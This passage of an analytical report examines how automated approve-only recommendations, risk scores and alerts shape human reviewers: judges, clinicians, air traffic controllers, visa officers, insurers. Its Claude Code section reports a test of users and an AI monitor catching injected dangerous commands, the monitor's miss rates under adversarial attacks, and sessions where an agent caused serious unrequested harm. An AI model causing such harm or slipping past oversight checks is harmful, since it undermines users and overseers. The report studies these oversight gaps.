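The recommendation halves the errors if the judge treats it purely as information. The extra loss brings back some of those errors and makes needless jailing much more common. All the additional needless jailings happen among the 400 harmless defendants whom the program recommended jailing. The judge jails 225 of them instead of 100.

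In this example, the judge still does far better with the recommendation than without it. But McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some situations any recommendation would lead to worse decisions than none, because the judge would ignore too much of what they know.

### When silence helps

One remedy in the model is for the software to give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. If the judge faces no extra penalty for either decision when there is no recommendation, choosing these cases well can make decisions at least as good on average as those of the judge or the software alone.

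Hiding a risk score can help in the same way, even though the judge then has less information. In another of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples, the chance of trouble is the average of the two clues. By their formulas, a judge with a Δ of 2 makes about 2.1 more errors per 100 cases than a judge who sees both clues and faces no extra loss. Hiding only the scores between roughly 40% and 60% would reduce these additional errors to 0.7, because the judge would decide those borderline cases without fear of contradicting the software. Hiding every score would raise them to 4.2.

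The benefit depends on a missing score being neutral. McLaughlin and Spiess note that judges may still feel pressure if it signals high or low risk. In an approve-only system, a missing approval does signal higher risk, so judges could treat it as a recommendation to refuse.

### Unequal blame in the review queue

Approving someone from the queue is riskier for a visa officer than refusing them. If the visitor overstays, the mistake may come to light, along with the fact that the software did not approve the application. A wrongful refusal leaves no such evidence. McLaughlin and Spiess describe the same imbalance among judges and doctors, who are much less likely to be sued for ordering an unnecessary test than for missing a disease.

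Officers would face some of this imbalance without software, but sorting can add to it. In the earlier worked example, about 13% of the reviewer's approvals from the full pile were mistaken. After the software took most of the easy approvals, that share rose to 22%, even though total errors fell. A manager who tracked only how often each officer's approvals went wrong would think the officer had become careless, and the officer could improve that figure by refusing more people.

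Officers also face pressures to approve, such as possible court review and the extra work of giving reasons for a refusal. IRCC's training may also correct what officers believe about files that weren't automatically approved, but it doesn't determine how a supervisor or a newspaper will treat a bad approval.

### Kentucky's lenient recommendations

Courts tend to introduce a risk score and its accompanying recommendation together, so it is usually hard to tell which one judges respond to. Kentucky introduced them separately, which allowed Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, to isolate the effect of the recommendation in about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013.

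Throughout that period, court staff scored each defendant from 0 to 24 on a checklist, mostly about criminal history. Scores up to 13 counted as low or moderate risk, and higher scores as high risk. A court officer described the case to a judge by phone, and the judge set bail within a few minutes. From 8 June 2011, a new state law recommended release without payment for everyone at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for the others. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

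The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants whom judges released without payment rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. Judges could already learn the risk level, so the recommendation should have changed little if they cared only about the information in it.

Part of that increase may have come from the scores, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional. Albright therefore compared defendants just below and just above the cut-off, who had almost the same score. Before the law, those just below the cut-off were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be released without payment than those just above it. Afterwards the gap was 12.7 points. Albright also compared defendants on either side of the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same, and estimated that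 judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, the recommendation itself accounted for 4.6 to 6.2 points. Since 16% of defendants just above the cut-off were released without payment, this was an increase of 30–40%.

The recommendation also affected judges' decisions when the score gave them almost no information. Among people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors, release without payment rose from 66% to about 81%.

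Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because if a released defendant caused trouble, the judge could point out that the legislature had recommended release. New York judges have said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, after a man released on low bail killed someone, a district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail had not matched the man's risk assessment.

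The study did not measure fear of blame directly, and other explanations would fit the same figures. Judges may have felt that they should follow the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to follow the recommendation than to explain an override. Whatever the reason, a recommendation changed the decisions of experienced judges who already had access to the underlying prediction.

An approve-only system gives officers little of this cover. Kentucky's judges received a lenient recommendation and then made the decision themselves. Software that approves the strongest visa applications by itself supports leniency only in cases that take no courage to approve, and gives officers no support with the doubtful ones. Albright cites a study of US immigration detention by David Hausman that found release rates fell by half after the authorities removed release recommendations from their software.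 The risk predictions changed at the same time, so the missing recommendations may not explain the whole fall.

### Release without a judge

Kentucky later adopted something very close to one-directional authority, although court staff applied a fixed rule instead of leaving the decision to software. Under its Administrative Release programme, which counties introduced between 2013 and 2017, defendants left jail without a judge considering their bail if they faced only non-violent, non-sexual minor charges from an approved list and scored below 8 on a risk scale from 2 to 12. About 21% of cases qualified, and judges decided the rest as before.

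In *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, Albright (2025) compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after each county joined the programme. Judges had been releasing 19.8% of eligible defendants with no financial conditions, and the programme raised this by 50.5 percentage points. Eligible defendants spent 42% fewer hours in jail before trial. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 points from 10.7%. New arrests rose by 0.7 points, which could be due to chance.

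Albright finds no evidence that judges became harsher towards ineligible defendants once the easiest cases had gone. The amounts these defendants had to pay for release stayed much the same. This is the most direct evidence from a court that automatic leniency for some people need not harm the others.

The result is reassuring, but Kentucky's queue differed from a visa queue in ways that probably helped. Judges still handled about four-fifths of all cases, so the mix they saw changed only modestly. Eligibility depended mainly on the charge, which any judge could see, and the Kentucky Supreme Court had set out the criteria. A judge therefore had little reason to think that an ineligible defendant had failed some deeper assessment. Canada's visitor-visa officers, who don't know the sorting rules, could more easily assume that the software had found a problem.

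### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

A risk assessment made almost no difference on average in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), who report the trial in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, believe it was the first of such a tool with real judges. The judge received the defendant's risk scores and a recommendation only if the case number was even. The table is calculated from their counts for the first 1,891 cases. A signature bond is a signed promise to return to court, with no payment before release.

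| Judge's decision | With assessment | Without assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.4% | 74.8% |
| Bail of up to $1,000 | 13.7% | 14.0% |
| Bail of more than $1,000 | 11.9% | 11.2% |

The trial had enough cases to rule out an average change in signature bonds of more than about four or five points. That excludes an effect as large as the 15-point rise in Kentucky, but the trial could easily have missed an effect limited to borderline defendants.

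An average effect can also be small because opposing changes cancel out. Imai and colleagues found tentative signs that the assessment made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high risk scores. These were preliminary results from the first year of a 30-month experiment.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's judges responded to a risk tool, but their own priorities changed its effects. In July 2002 the state introduced a score for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who would normally go to jail or prison. If the score was low enough, a box on the judge's worksheet recommended an alternative punishment. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that defendants who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed out, and their sentences were about 23%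 shorter.

But judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations for an alternative punishment. The share of people locked up and the average sentence did not change overall, because judges' harsher treatment of high scorers offset their leniency towards low scorers. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

One reason was age. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them higher scores, but judges have traditionally been more lenient with them. The tool raised young defendants' chance of being locked up by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, and would have raised it by about 15 if judges had always followed it. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that full compliance would have meant less incarceration overall but longer sentences for the young.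 By departing from the tool, judges protected young defendants but kept the state from getting some of the benefit it wanted.

Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders worked in the opposite direction to an approve-only system, because it could only support harsher treatment. A high score raised the top of the recommended sentencing range by 50%, 100% or 300%, and a low score left it unchanged. Stevenson and Doleac (2023) report in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessments at Sentencing* that sentences for sexual assault rose after Virginia introduced the tool, but those for rape fell.

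In their earlier paper, they suggest that a low score acted as a "political shield". Judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. When the tool did not flag a defendant, a judge could be lenient with less fear of blame. If that is right, people can treat the absence of a flag from a one-way tool as advice in the opposite direction. An approve-only tool could likewise make refusal feel safer when it does not approve a case. This explanation is a conjecture, and it does not by itself account for the rise in sexual-assault sentences.

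### Why the results differ

The studies measured different things. Albright's first study measured the type of bail that judges set, which can change without much effect on how many people stay in jail. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) concluded that the reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools. *Man and Machine*, a review of the wider research by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), also found at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions so far.

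The judges also differed in how lenient they were to begin with. Before Kentucky's law, judges released about a third of defendants without payment, while the new recommendation covered 90% of cases, so it contradicted many of their usual decisions. In Dane County, about three-quarters of defendants got a signature bond even without the assessment, which left less room for judges to become more lenient.

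Judges in the two states also faced different consequences for ignoring the advice. A Kentucky judge had to give a reason for overriding a recommendation that came from the legislature. In Virginia, a judge normally had to justify in writing any sentence outside the recommended range. The tool widened that range to include alternative punishments for low-risk defendants, but jailing them remained within it, so judges could ignore the tool's lenient advice without giving a reason. That fits McLaughlin and Spiess's model, in which advice affects decisions only through the information it provides if there is no penalty for going against it. It also fits a broader pattern that Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) describe in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*: judges in many American courts often override recommendations to release people.

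The model also predicts that the fear of blame will matter most when the right decision is unclear, because someone who is sure of the answer doesn't expect to be blamed for a mistake. Dane County's judges had a police officer's sworn account and sometimes heard from lawyers on both sides, whereas Kentucky's had a phone call of a few minutes. Visa officers also work quickly, so they are probably closer to Kentucky's judges. How much they fear blame depends largely on whether a manager reviewing a bad approval asks what the file showed at the time, or why they approved someone the software had not.

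## Repetition and alert fatigue

Fear of blame can affect a reviewer's first decision, but habits take longer to form because reviewers must first learn what the queue usually contains. To a reviewer, the queue is much like a stream of alerts, where each case is a warning that something may be wrong.

### Yield and the direction of drift

The yield of a queue is the share of its cases that merit the adverse decision:

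yield = bad cases in the queue ÷ all cases in the queue

When bad cases are rare, the yield can be low even if the software clears nearly all the harmless ones. Suppose a programmer's software agent proposes 10,000 commands over several months, and ten of them would do serious damage. A sorting rule lets the agent run commands that look recoverable and sends those that look irreversible to the programmer. The programmer receives nine of the ten dangerous commands and about 500 (5%) of the 9,990 harmless ones. The yield is therefore 9 ÷ 509, or 1.8%, with about 55 harmless prompts for each dangerous one. To reach a yield of 50%, the rule could send the programmer only about one in 1,100 harmless commands.

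A programmer who approved all 509 prompts without reading them would be right 98% of the time. In a queue with a high enough yield, a reviewer could do almost as well by refusing everything. The table shows how often a reviewer who always gave the same answer would be correct in four queues. The drug alerts come from a study that found only 28 of 382 alerts clinically appropriate, cited in Pharmaceutical Press' *What is alert fatigue in healthcare?* (2026). The visa queues come from the earlier worked example.

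| Queue | Yield | Easiest habit | How often the habit is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands from the software agent | 1.8% | Approve | 98% |
| Drug alerts in an emergency department | 7.3% | Override the alert | 93% |
| Visas, software approves 75% of sound applications | 47% | None | 53% |
| Visas, software approves 90% of sound applications | 65% | Refuse | 65% |

When the yield is near 50%, reviewers gain little by giving the same answer every time. They have more reason to approve by default as it falls, and to refuse by default as it rises. This differs from the prevalence effect, in which people still read each case but change how much evidence they require.

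In *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022) use a simple formula for how such a habit grows:

new habit strength = old strength + learning rate × (latest action − old strength)

The latest action counts as 1 if the person gave the habitual response and 0 if not. With a learning rate of 0.05, one of three the researchers tried, habit strength rises from 0 to 0.40 after ten identical responses and 0.92 after fifty. A single different response then lowers it only to 0.88. Over time, habit strength settles near the share of cases in which the person gives the habitual response.

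The formula works equally well for approvals and refusals, but nearly all the research on alert fatigue concerns low-yield streams, so the drift towards refusal is mostly an inference. The experiments with dots and galaxies give some reason to doubt it, since people without feedback seemed to distrust an answer they had given many times in a row.

### Drug-safety alerts

Hospital software checks each prescription against the patient's allergies, other drugs and test results, and interrupts the prescriber if it finds a possible problem. The prescriber can change the prescription or override the alert. Overriding is like approving a queued case, because the prescriber decides that the problem the software flagged doesn't justify stopping.

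Prescribers override most of these alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies, in which override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) estimates an average override rate of 79.8% for drug interaction alerts alone.

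Many of these overrides are sensible. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts compared prescribers' reasons with guidelines and patient records, and judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. The share varied widely by type of alert, with 63% to 100% judged appropriate for allergy alerts and 14% to 57% for warnings about older patients.

A low yield across all alerts can also hide a high yield in one group of them. *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* (Edrees, Amato and Wong, 2020) examined more than 16,000 interaction alerts. Prescribers overrode nearly 96% of them, and 45.4% of those overrides were appropriate. They overrode 87% of high-priority alerts, but only 0.5% of those overrides were appropriate. A prescriber who had learned from the full set of alerts that they rarely matter would be wrong about the high-priority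 ones.

The largest recent study, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026), covers 101,492 allergy alerts at an Alabama hospital in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them, and 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, such as anaphylaxis.

Masud and colleagues checked whether the patient had taken the drug before, but did not have experts judge each override. The patient had taken the drug before in 70% of alerts, and in 52% they had taken it after someone recorded the allergy. Most of those overrides were probably right. But prescribers overrode 98.9% of alerts about drugs the patient had already taken and 98.8% of the others. The difference would probably be bigger if prescribers were considering each alert. Some doctors at the hospital said they expected the alerts and picked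 a meaningless reason to get past them.

Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* that a high override rate alone does not prove alert fatigue. They consider similar override rates across every type of alert stronger evidence, because tired prescribers stop distinguishing between alerts. By that standard, the Alabama prescribers look fatigued.

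According to *Rising drug allergy alert overrides in electronic health records*, by Topaz, Seger and colleagues, doctors at two Boston hospitals between 2004 and 2013 still seemed to distinguish between alerts. They overrode 74.6% of alerts about the exact drug in the patient's allergy record and 89.1% of those about another drug in the same group. In Alabama, the corresponding rates were 98.7% and 99.0%.

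Even when prescribers respond to alerts, they may not respond to the ones that matter. Young, Baysari and colleagues (2026), in *Electronic medical record-integrated opioid-related drug-drug interaction alerts and associated harm*, studied 1,144 patients taking opioids at five Australian hospitals, some of which introduced alerts for drug interactions. The alerts reduced the number of patients with a potential interaction but not the number with one that pharmacists considered clinically relevant. Only 0.6% of potential interactions led to harm, so a doctor would see more than 150 of them for each one that led to harm.

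### Whether acceptance falls with repetition

The Boston doctors overrode 77.4% of alerts the first time they appeared and 89.7% of repeats. A simpler explanation than fatigue is that an alert is more likely to come back if the doctor has already overridden it and kept prescribing the drug. If the patient tolerated the drug, overriding the repeat was correct. The overall override rate rose over the decade, but only from 83.3% to 87.6%.

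*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) compared two explanations for alert fatigue. Clinicians may have too much information to pick out the useful alerts, or they may stop noticing an alert as it becomes familiar. The study used records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York, who received roughly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening.

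Clinicians who received more reminders accepted a smaller share of them. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% drop in the likelihood of accepting any one reminder, so three more would correspond to a drop of about two-thirds. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

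Familiarity alone did not seem to reduce acceptance. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders from their introduction and found no steady decline. However, they cite another study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Their own results suggest that uninformative alerts reduce acceptance more than the passage of time does, though the clinicians they compared also differed in other ways.

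Wang and colleagues found clearer signs of habit in doctors' responses to a single alert at a Singapore hospital. The alert appeared whenever a doctor opened the record of a patient whose urinary catheter had been in place for a long time, and prompted the doctor to consider whether the patient still needed it. Doctors could order the catheter's removal, give a reason for keeping it, or dismiss the alert, in which case it returned the next time anyone opened the record.

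The 1,152 doctors dismissed 91.2% of 66,049 alerts, and about four-fifths of those dismissals took less than three seconds. The average time per alert fell from 5.90 seconds at a doctor's first exposure to 2.43 seconds at the 60th. Doctors with a stronger record of dismissing the alert were more likely to dismiss the next one, even after the researchers allowed for stable differences between doctors. The pattern held for everyone from interns to senior specialists.

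Saving some of this time is harmless, since nobody needs to read the same text 60 times. Doctors may also have opened the record for something more urgent, which is the reason a clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* gave for dismissing an alert about a patient's resuscitation status. But the catheter alert required a fresh judgement about each patient, and each patient triggered more than 30 alerts on average. Doctors were repeatedly putting off a question they could have answered in a few clicks.

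A visa officer might see the same weakness in file after file, such as little travel history, and stop looking for what might outweigh it. This is the closer parallel to alert fatigue, because each file concerns a different person and the officer can't dismiss one and wait for it to return.

### False alarms in aviation

People who have heard too many false alarms may respond slowly or not at all to a true one, which aviation researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) distinguishes two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means acting when it sounds, and reliance means assuming all is well while it is silent. False alarms tend to reduce compliance, while missed dangers tend to reduce reliance.

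Under one-directional authority, a case the software settles automatically corresponds to an alarm staying silent. People rely on the software when they assume the cases it settled were sound, and comply with it when they treat a queued case as a likely problem. Because reviewers see the software's false alarms but rarely its misses, they may learn to take the queue less seriously but have little reason to trust the automatic decisions less.

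The best field evidence complicates the idea that frequent false alarms lead people to ignore true ones. Air traffic controllers receive a conflict alert when software predicts that two aircraft will come too close together. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) used radar records to study 497 of these alerts at five American facilities. They checked whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed course and how quickly, and whether the aircraft actually came too close.

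About 47% of the alerts were false. But controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late, nor did their aircraft come too close to each other more often. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) write that they had expected a cry-wolf effect, because it had partly explained some aircraft collisions.

The main reason for the difference is probably that controllers did not depend on the alert. They were already watching the traffic and often acted before the alert sounded. Also, slightly more than half of the alerts were true, so ignoring them all would have been a poor habit. The study compared only five facilities, so it could have missed a modest effect.

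Other alarms in air traffic control have a much lower yield. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 91% of warnings about low-flying aircraft and 62% of conflict alerts at en-route centres were a nuisance. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024), experts judged almost all of about 300 short-term conflict alerts to be false. Of 26 controllers surveyed, 19 said that false alerts increased their workload, and ten said that false alerts reduced their awareness of the traffic. The survey recorded the controllers' impressions and did not test whether they missed true alerts.

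Reviewers are more likely to stay attentive when few alerts are useful if, like controllers, they already know the situation when an alert arrives. The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County were in a similar position because they had heard the call before they saw the score. A visa officer, however, usually opens a file knowing nothing about the applicant.

### Permission prompts in Claude Code

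Claude Code is a software agent that writes and runs code on a programmer's computer. In its manual mode, it asks the user before taking actions that could have consequences. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high rate doesn't show that users approve carelessly.

To test whether people would notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked on code in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were part of an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary prompt. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

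By Anthropic's counts, the testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. "Auto mode", in which a separate AI model checks each action instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

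The testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the software missed, or about 5%, so combining both checks would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. People might do better if they saw only the prompts that remained after an automated check, but the trial did not test that.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This fits the idea that repetition wears down attention. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start. Even the early rate was very low, so repetition within a session explains only part of the problem. Many testers may already have been in the habit of approving prompts before the session began.

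The test environment could have made people less careful, because they had none of their own work to lose, or more careful, because they knew someone was evaluating them. The comparison also leaves out how often auto mode blocks harmless commands, which matters because software that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Auto mode blocked at least one command in about 10% of sessions at the company Gusto, which suggests that it does not constantly interrupt the work.

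Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap, and an AI model graded the sessions.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. A plan is more often worth changing, and the user can check it against what they wanted from the work. Someone asked to approve one command among dozens may have to work out what it does and why the agent needs it.

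Tired users can also change which actions need their approval. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. These users have let actions run without review, probably more often to avoid interruptions than because they had decided the actions were harmless.

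### Leaving only irreversible actions to people

Asking people to approve only irreversible actions reduces the number of prompts, which should help. But it may not much increase the share of prompts that involve a dangerous action, because users want most of the irreversible actions they are asked about, such as routinely sending emails, publishing code and deleting old files. In the earlier example, the programmer sees only 509 of the agent's 10,000 commands, but 500 of those are harmless. If the programmer did as well as the testers, they would stop about one of the nine dangerous commands. They would be on record as approving the other eight, which would cause irreversible damage.

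People who review a software agent's actions risk approving out of habit, but visa officers with a high-yield queue, where most cases warrant refusal, would risk refusing out of habit. Designers therefore need to know a queue's yield to tell which mistake its reviewers are likely to make.

One way to raise the yield for an agent is to let software block actions as well as allow them. When auto mode blocks a command, Claude usually finds a safer way to do the work or asks the user to authorise it. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system returns to asking the user about each action. Blocking is normally the recoverable choice, though it may look like an adverse decision, because the user can still run the command later. Running the command may be permanent. A visa office can't use this approach, because a block by its software would be a refusal.

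Auto mode also allows actions that it judges safe, including some that nobody can undo, and it let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the trial. In separate tests with attacks designed to find its weaknesses, it still missed 7% after improvements. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This review is more likely to work if such requests are rare and the person already knows what the change should do, as controllers know the traffic before an alert sounds. Someone who has already answered dozens of prompts that afternoon will probably approve the request.

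## Health insurance: software approves, clinicians refuse

Health insurance is probably where one-directional authority affects the most people. American insurers require prior authorization for many treatments, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's agreement to pay before treating the patient. Insurers made nearly 53 million of these decisions in 2024 in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the federal insurance programme for people who are over 65 or disabled. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, cites this figure from KFF, a health-policy research organisation, in a court complaint (EFF, 2026).

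Insurers have used simple decision rules to approve treatment for years, and many now use AI as well, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). In a survey of 93 insurers in 16 states, 84% used AI or machine learning for tasks that included prior authorization. Many insurers also promised in 2025 that medical professionals would review any refusal involving a clinical question, which still allows software to approve requests without that review.

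### A request in Medicare's pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, seldom required prior authorization before 2026. In January 2026 it began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model (WISeR) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot covers 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, such as steroid injections in the spine. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, chose a technology company in each state to review prior authorization requests.

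Suppose a doctor in Ohio wants to give a patient one of these injections. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) describes the process. The doctor sends the patient's records to the company (the vendor), either directly or through the contractor that processes Medicare claims in the region. The vendor first checks the basic details. If the patient's Medicare number is wrong, for example, the vendor dismisses the request without considering whether the patient needs the injection, and the doctor has to submit a new request.

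If the details are in order, the vendor uses software and clinicians to compare the records with Medicare's coverage rules. CMS says in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that it wants "auto-approvals" wherever possible. An approval lasts 120 days. Before the vendor can refuse a request, a clinician with relevant expertise must review it and confirm that it does not meet the rules.

The vendor normally has three days to answer, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. After a refusal, the doctor can send more evidence as many times as they like and ask to discuss the case with one of the vendor's clinicians. The doctor can also give the injection anyway, wait for Medicare to refuse the bill, and appeal.

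A clinician must therefore review every refusal of a request, but patients and doctors can also lose out in ways that involve no clinical judgement. Dismissing a request, for example, delays treatment. Doctors may skip prior authorization and have the vendor review the bill afterwards, but if they do not send the records within 45 days, the contractor refuses to pay.

CMS's guide sets no minimum time for the clinician's review and has no rule about whether the clinician may see the software's assessment first. These details matter because people in the mammogram and flight experiments often followed a wrong suggestion when they were shown one.

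Doctors in the pilot can also earn an exemption if they make at least ten requests in an assessment period and the vendor approves at least 90% of them. The first exemptions were due to start in July 2026. Exemptions spare reliable doctors a lot of paperwork, but they also change the mix of requests that remain. Suppose half of all requests come from doctors whose requests are 95% sound and half from doctors whose requests are 70% sound. If the first group is exempted, the share of requests reaching the software that merit refusal rises from 17.5% to 30%.

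### What state laws require of the reviewer

Several states reserve medical refusals for people, but some of their laws only stop an insurer from relying on AI alone. Illinois, for example, requires a "clinical peer" to make any refusal based on medical necessity and does not allow an automated process to be the sole decision-maker. Under such a rule, an insurer can still issue a refusal that software recommended, provided that a clinician adopts it.

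California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits software from refusing, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed clinician must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The clinician may still see the software's findings, so in practice the law differs from Illinois's mainly in what it requires the clinician to consider.

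Texas went further in 2025 with SB 815, which bars an insurer's reviewers from using an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly". On a strict reading, a doctor who refused a treatment because software had recommended refusal would break that rule. The state's insurance commissioner can inspect the systems at any time. According to KFF, Washington's SB 5395 requires insurers to apply AI fairly and equitably, without discriminating against patients.

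Software that can only approve requests easily complies with all these rules about refusals, because it never issues one. It is less clear whether the software "partly" makes a refusal when it sends a request to a clinician. A similar question has arisen under European law on automated decisions.

The state laws also leave large gaps. Most cover judgements of medical necessity but not necessarily administrative refusals, such as a finding that a plan excludes the treatment. Most workers insured through an employer are in plans that the employer funds itself, which federal law generally exempts from state insurance rules. The Trump administration has asked Congress to override many state AI laws.

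Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, raises a more basic objection in KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*. He said most of the state legislation he has seen requires a person to sign off on the AI's decision without specifying how much review is enough. Over time, he said, people tend to get lazy and approve whatever the computer suggests. California's list of things to consider answers part of this objection, but an inspector would still have trouble proving that a clinician had considered them.

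Insurers emphasise the speed of approvals. In February 2026, Optum, owned by the insurer UnitedHealth Group, presented its new prior authorization technology as a way to reduce friction. A trade group for non-profit insurers argued that dealing with many different state laws takes time away from getting patients the right care. Most requests end in approval and those patients gain nothing from waiting, which is a reason to let software approve quickly but has little bearing on how carefully a clinician should examine the rest.

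### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known example of cursory review predates most of these laws. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours altogether. Software compared each patient's diagnosis with the test or treatment billed and flagged claims that did not match Cigna's list. Company doctors then signed the refusals in batches.

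These were bills for care patients had already received, so refusals could leave them with costs but did not delay treatment. Cigna's chief executive, David Cordani, told Congress in 2026 that AI is "never used for a denial", and a spokesperson said the company's process for refusing claims "is not powered by AI".

That may well be true, since a computer can compare two codes without any machine learning. But it doesn't answer the complaint that doctors were refusing claims without reading them. At an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, they could have looked properly at a few claims, but not at most of them. Cigna's process would pass the first test of human control, because a doctor acted before each refusal. It would also arguably satisfy a law that only stops software from deciding alone. California's law is harder to satisfy because it requires considering the patient's history, which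 nobody can do in about a second. That law also applies to algorithms and other software as well as AI.

Regulators can sometimes act against bulk refusals without any law on AI. In a case KFF describes, the US Department of Labor accused a claims administrator of refusing claims automatically, without assessing medical necessity for each patient. The settlement created a fund to compensate patients.

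### How Medicare pays its vendors

Vendors in the WISeR pilot earn money when Medicare does not pay for a treatment. CMS calculates the payment for each qualifying refusal as follows:

payment = typical cost of the treatment × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The typical cost is what Medicare usually spends in that area when a patient has the treatment. The discount is the share of such claims that Medicare was already refusing in 2025 for lack of medical necessity. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the vendor's accuracy and timeliness.

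Suppose the treatment costs Medicare $1,000 and the discount is 10%. A vendor with the top quality score earns 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.25 = $225 for refusing it and nothing for approving it. With the worst score, the vendor earns $202.50 for refusing it. If the quality score were the only penalty, a vendor could fall from the best score to the worst and still increase its earnings by making about 11% more refusals that qualify for payment.

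CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several protections against this. The agency audits decisions, and it can withhold payment from a vendor or remove it from the pilot. A vendor earns at most one payment per patient for each treatment, no matter how often the doctor resubmits the request. It bears the cost of every extra review, and it loses the payment if the doctor later succeeds with a new request or an appeal.

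These protections work best when doctors persist. Suppose a wrongful refusal earns the vendor $225 if the doctor gives up, and costs it $50 for another review if the doctor resubmits successfully. The vendor would then profit on average from wrongful refusals if more than about 18% of doctors gave up. The real cost of a review is not public, and the threat of removal could easily outweigh the gain. CMS still needs to audit refusals that nobody challenges, because the vendor could profit from the wrongful ones.

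Exemptions create another conflict of interest, because a vendor earns nothing from an exempt doctor. It therefore has a financial reason to keep doctors below the 90% approval rate, although exemptions also save it the cost of reviewing requests. None of this proves that money has led any clinician to refuse a request. CMS pays the vendor, and CMS's payment rules do not cover how the vendor pays its clinicians.

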